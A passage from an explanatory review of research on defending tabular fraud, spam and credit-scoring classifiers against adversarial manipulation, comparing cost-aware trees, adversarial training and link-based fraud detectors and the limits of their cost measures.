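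They also balanced the datasets so that half the records were fraudulent. Real fraud is much rarer, so the same loss of accuracy on legitimate payments would produce many more false alarms for each fraud caught.

### Trees that allow for cost

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* builds the attacker's costs into the growth of decision trees. An expert rates the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The higher the rating, the less the attacker is allowed to move the feature in that direction.

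An ordinary training program picks the split that best separates the classes. For each possible split, the cost-aware program finds the training records that attackers could push across the threshold and assigns each of them to whichever side makes the split worse. It then picks the split with the best result after this reassignment. In the paper's example, one split classifies all six records correctly, but attackers can push two of them across, which leaves four correct. Another split classifies only five correctly, but attackers can't push any records across it, so it still gets five right under attack.

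Chen and colleagues applied this to a detector of spam links on Twitter. Many of the detector's features describe the chain of redirections behind a link. Chen and colleagues rated the cost of lengthening the geographical distance a chain covers as negligible and the cost of shortening it as high. The best of 19 models raised the minimal cost of evasion, as measured by an exact solver, to 10.6 times that of an ordinary model. It was also more accurate and raised fewer false alarms than a model trained for l-infinity robustness.

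The costs in this comparison are relative weights derived from the same expert ratings, so a tenfold increase could mean a rise from 1 cent to 10 cents or from $10 to $100. Only the rise to $100 would deter someone who gains $50. The researchers also had to tune the limits on how far attackers could move features by experiment, because assuming looser limits generally made the models less accurate but not always more robust.

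### Real card fraud

Before passing payment records to a model, payment companies usually add computed features, such as the number of payments made with a card in the past 24 hours. A fraudster can't set this number directly, but can reset it to 1 by switching to another stolen card. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) therefore let simulated attackers change only the raw payment, then recalculated or estimated the computed features.

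Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai had about 34 million real online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. They used interviews with fraud experts to assign a cost to each kind of change, scaled so that the largest changes of every kind add up to 100. The cost is 3 for hiding the network, 4 for faking the location, up to 26 for changing the amount, and 49 for using a completely different card.

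Melo and colleagues measured how well the model caught fraud while flagging at most 1% of legitimate payments. Adversarial training lowered this measure by 4% to 7% when there was no attack. Without the training, moderate attacks lowered it by about 30%, and the strongest left the model no better than guessing. As in the spam study, training against larger attacks didn't always make the model more robust. Melo and colleagues call their costs illustrative, and a scale from 0 to 100 can't show whether an attack would still have been profitable.

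### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test attacks on tables more often than defences. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review from 2025, includes 19 studies that tested their attacks against no defence. Another 19 included defences, but 15 of those tried only one. Adversarial training was the most common defence.

It was also the strongest defence that Zeng and colleagues tested in 2026. A simpler precaution, clipping numbers more than three standard deviations from the average, didn't protect reliably in their tests. But they limited attackers by distance and validity rules, so their results don't show which defence would cost a fraudster the most.

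Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, measured how attacks on a credit-scoring model change the lender's expected loss. For each loan, this is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the lender would lose, times the amount owed. Small attacks raised the total expected loss by about 5%, and adversarial training reduced this damage. Training did less to improve how the model ranked borrowers. Under attack, it raised the chance that the model rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer only from 65.8% to 66.6%. The attacker could change each scaled feature by up to 0.05 at no cost, and the paper doesn't state what the attacker gains, so we can't infer from the lender's higher loss what an attack would earn.

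Work on strategic classification weighs the benefit of a decision against the cost of changing features, but it usually measures that cost with a Mahalanobis distance, which scales changes by how the features vary together in the data (*Beyond Rational Illusion*, 2026). *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) considers the operator's costs instead, comparing repeatedly retraining a model on manipulated records with giving a foundation model examples as context.

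*When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) is closest to the earlier work on attackers' costs. It studies fraud detectors that classify an account or review partly by its links to others, such as a shared device or product. Attackers can add or remove links, at a different cost for each kind. The paper compares these detectors with versions that don't use the links, which is the deletion baseline applied to links instead of columns. In 58 of 90 settings, detectors trained without attacks did worse under attack than the versions without links.

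Their remedy doesn't always require deleting links. If an account has no links of some kind, adding one fake link determines everything the detector learns from that kind, but adding one to an account with 20 has much less effect. The detector can therefore ignore a kind of link until an account has, say, five of them, so the owner of an account with none has to buy five. This worked better than either deleting or reweighting the links for 2 of the 17 kinds tested. In both cases, the links were informative and some of the fraudulent accounts had none. A broader procedure for choosing which links to use was never significantly worse than ignoring them all, but on real data it mostly ignored them.

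Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also consider making links harder to fake, for example with identity checks, to raise the attacker's costs without retraining the detector. They ranked the kinds of link by how much an attacker could gain per unit of cost. In 15 of 16 cases, the ranking correctly identified the kind where a higher price would most increase the budget needed to make the links useless to the detector. Their prices are relative too, so an operator would still need to know what attackers pay and earn to tell whether the increase makes fraud unprofitable.
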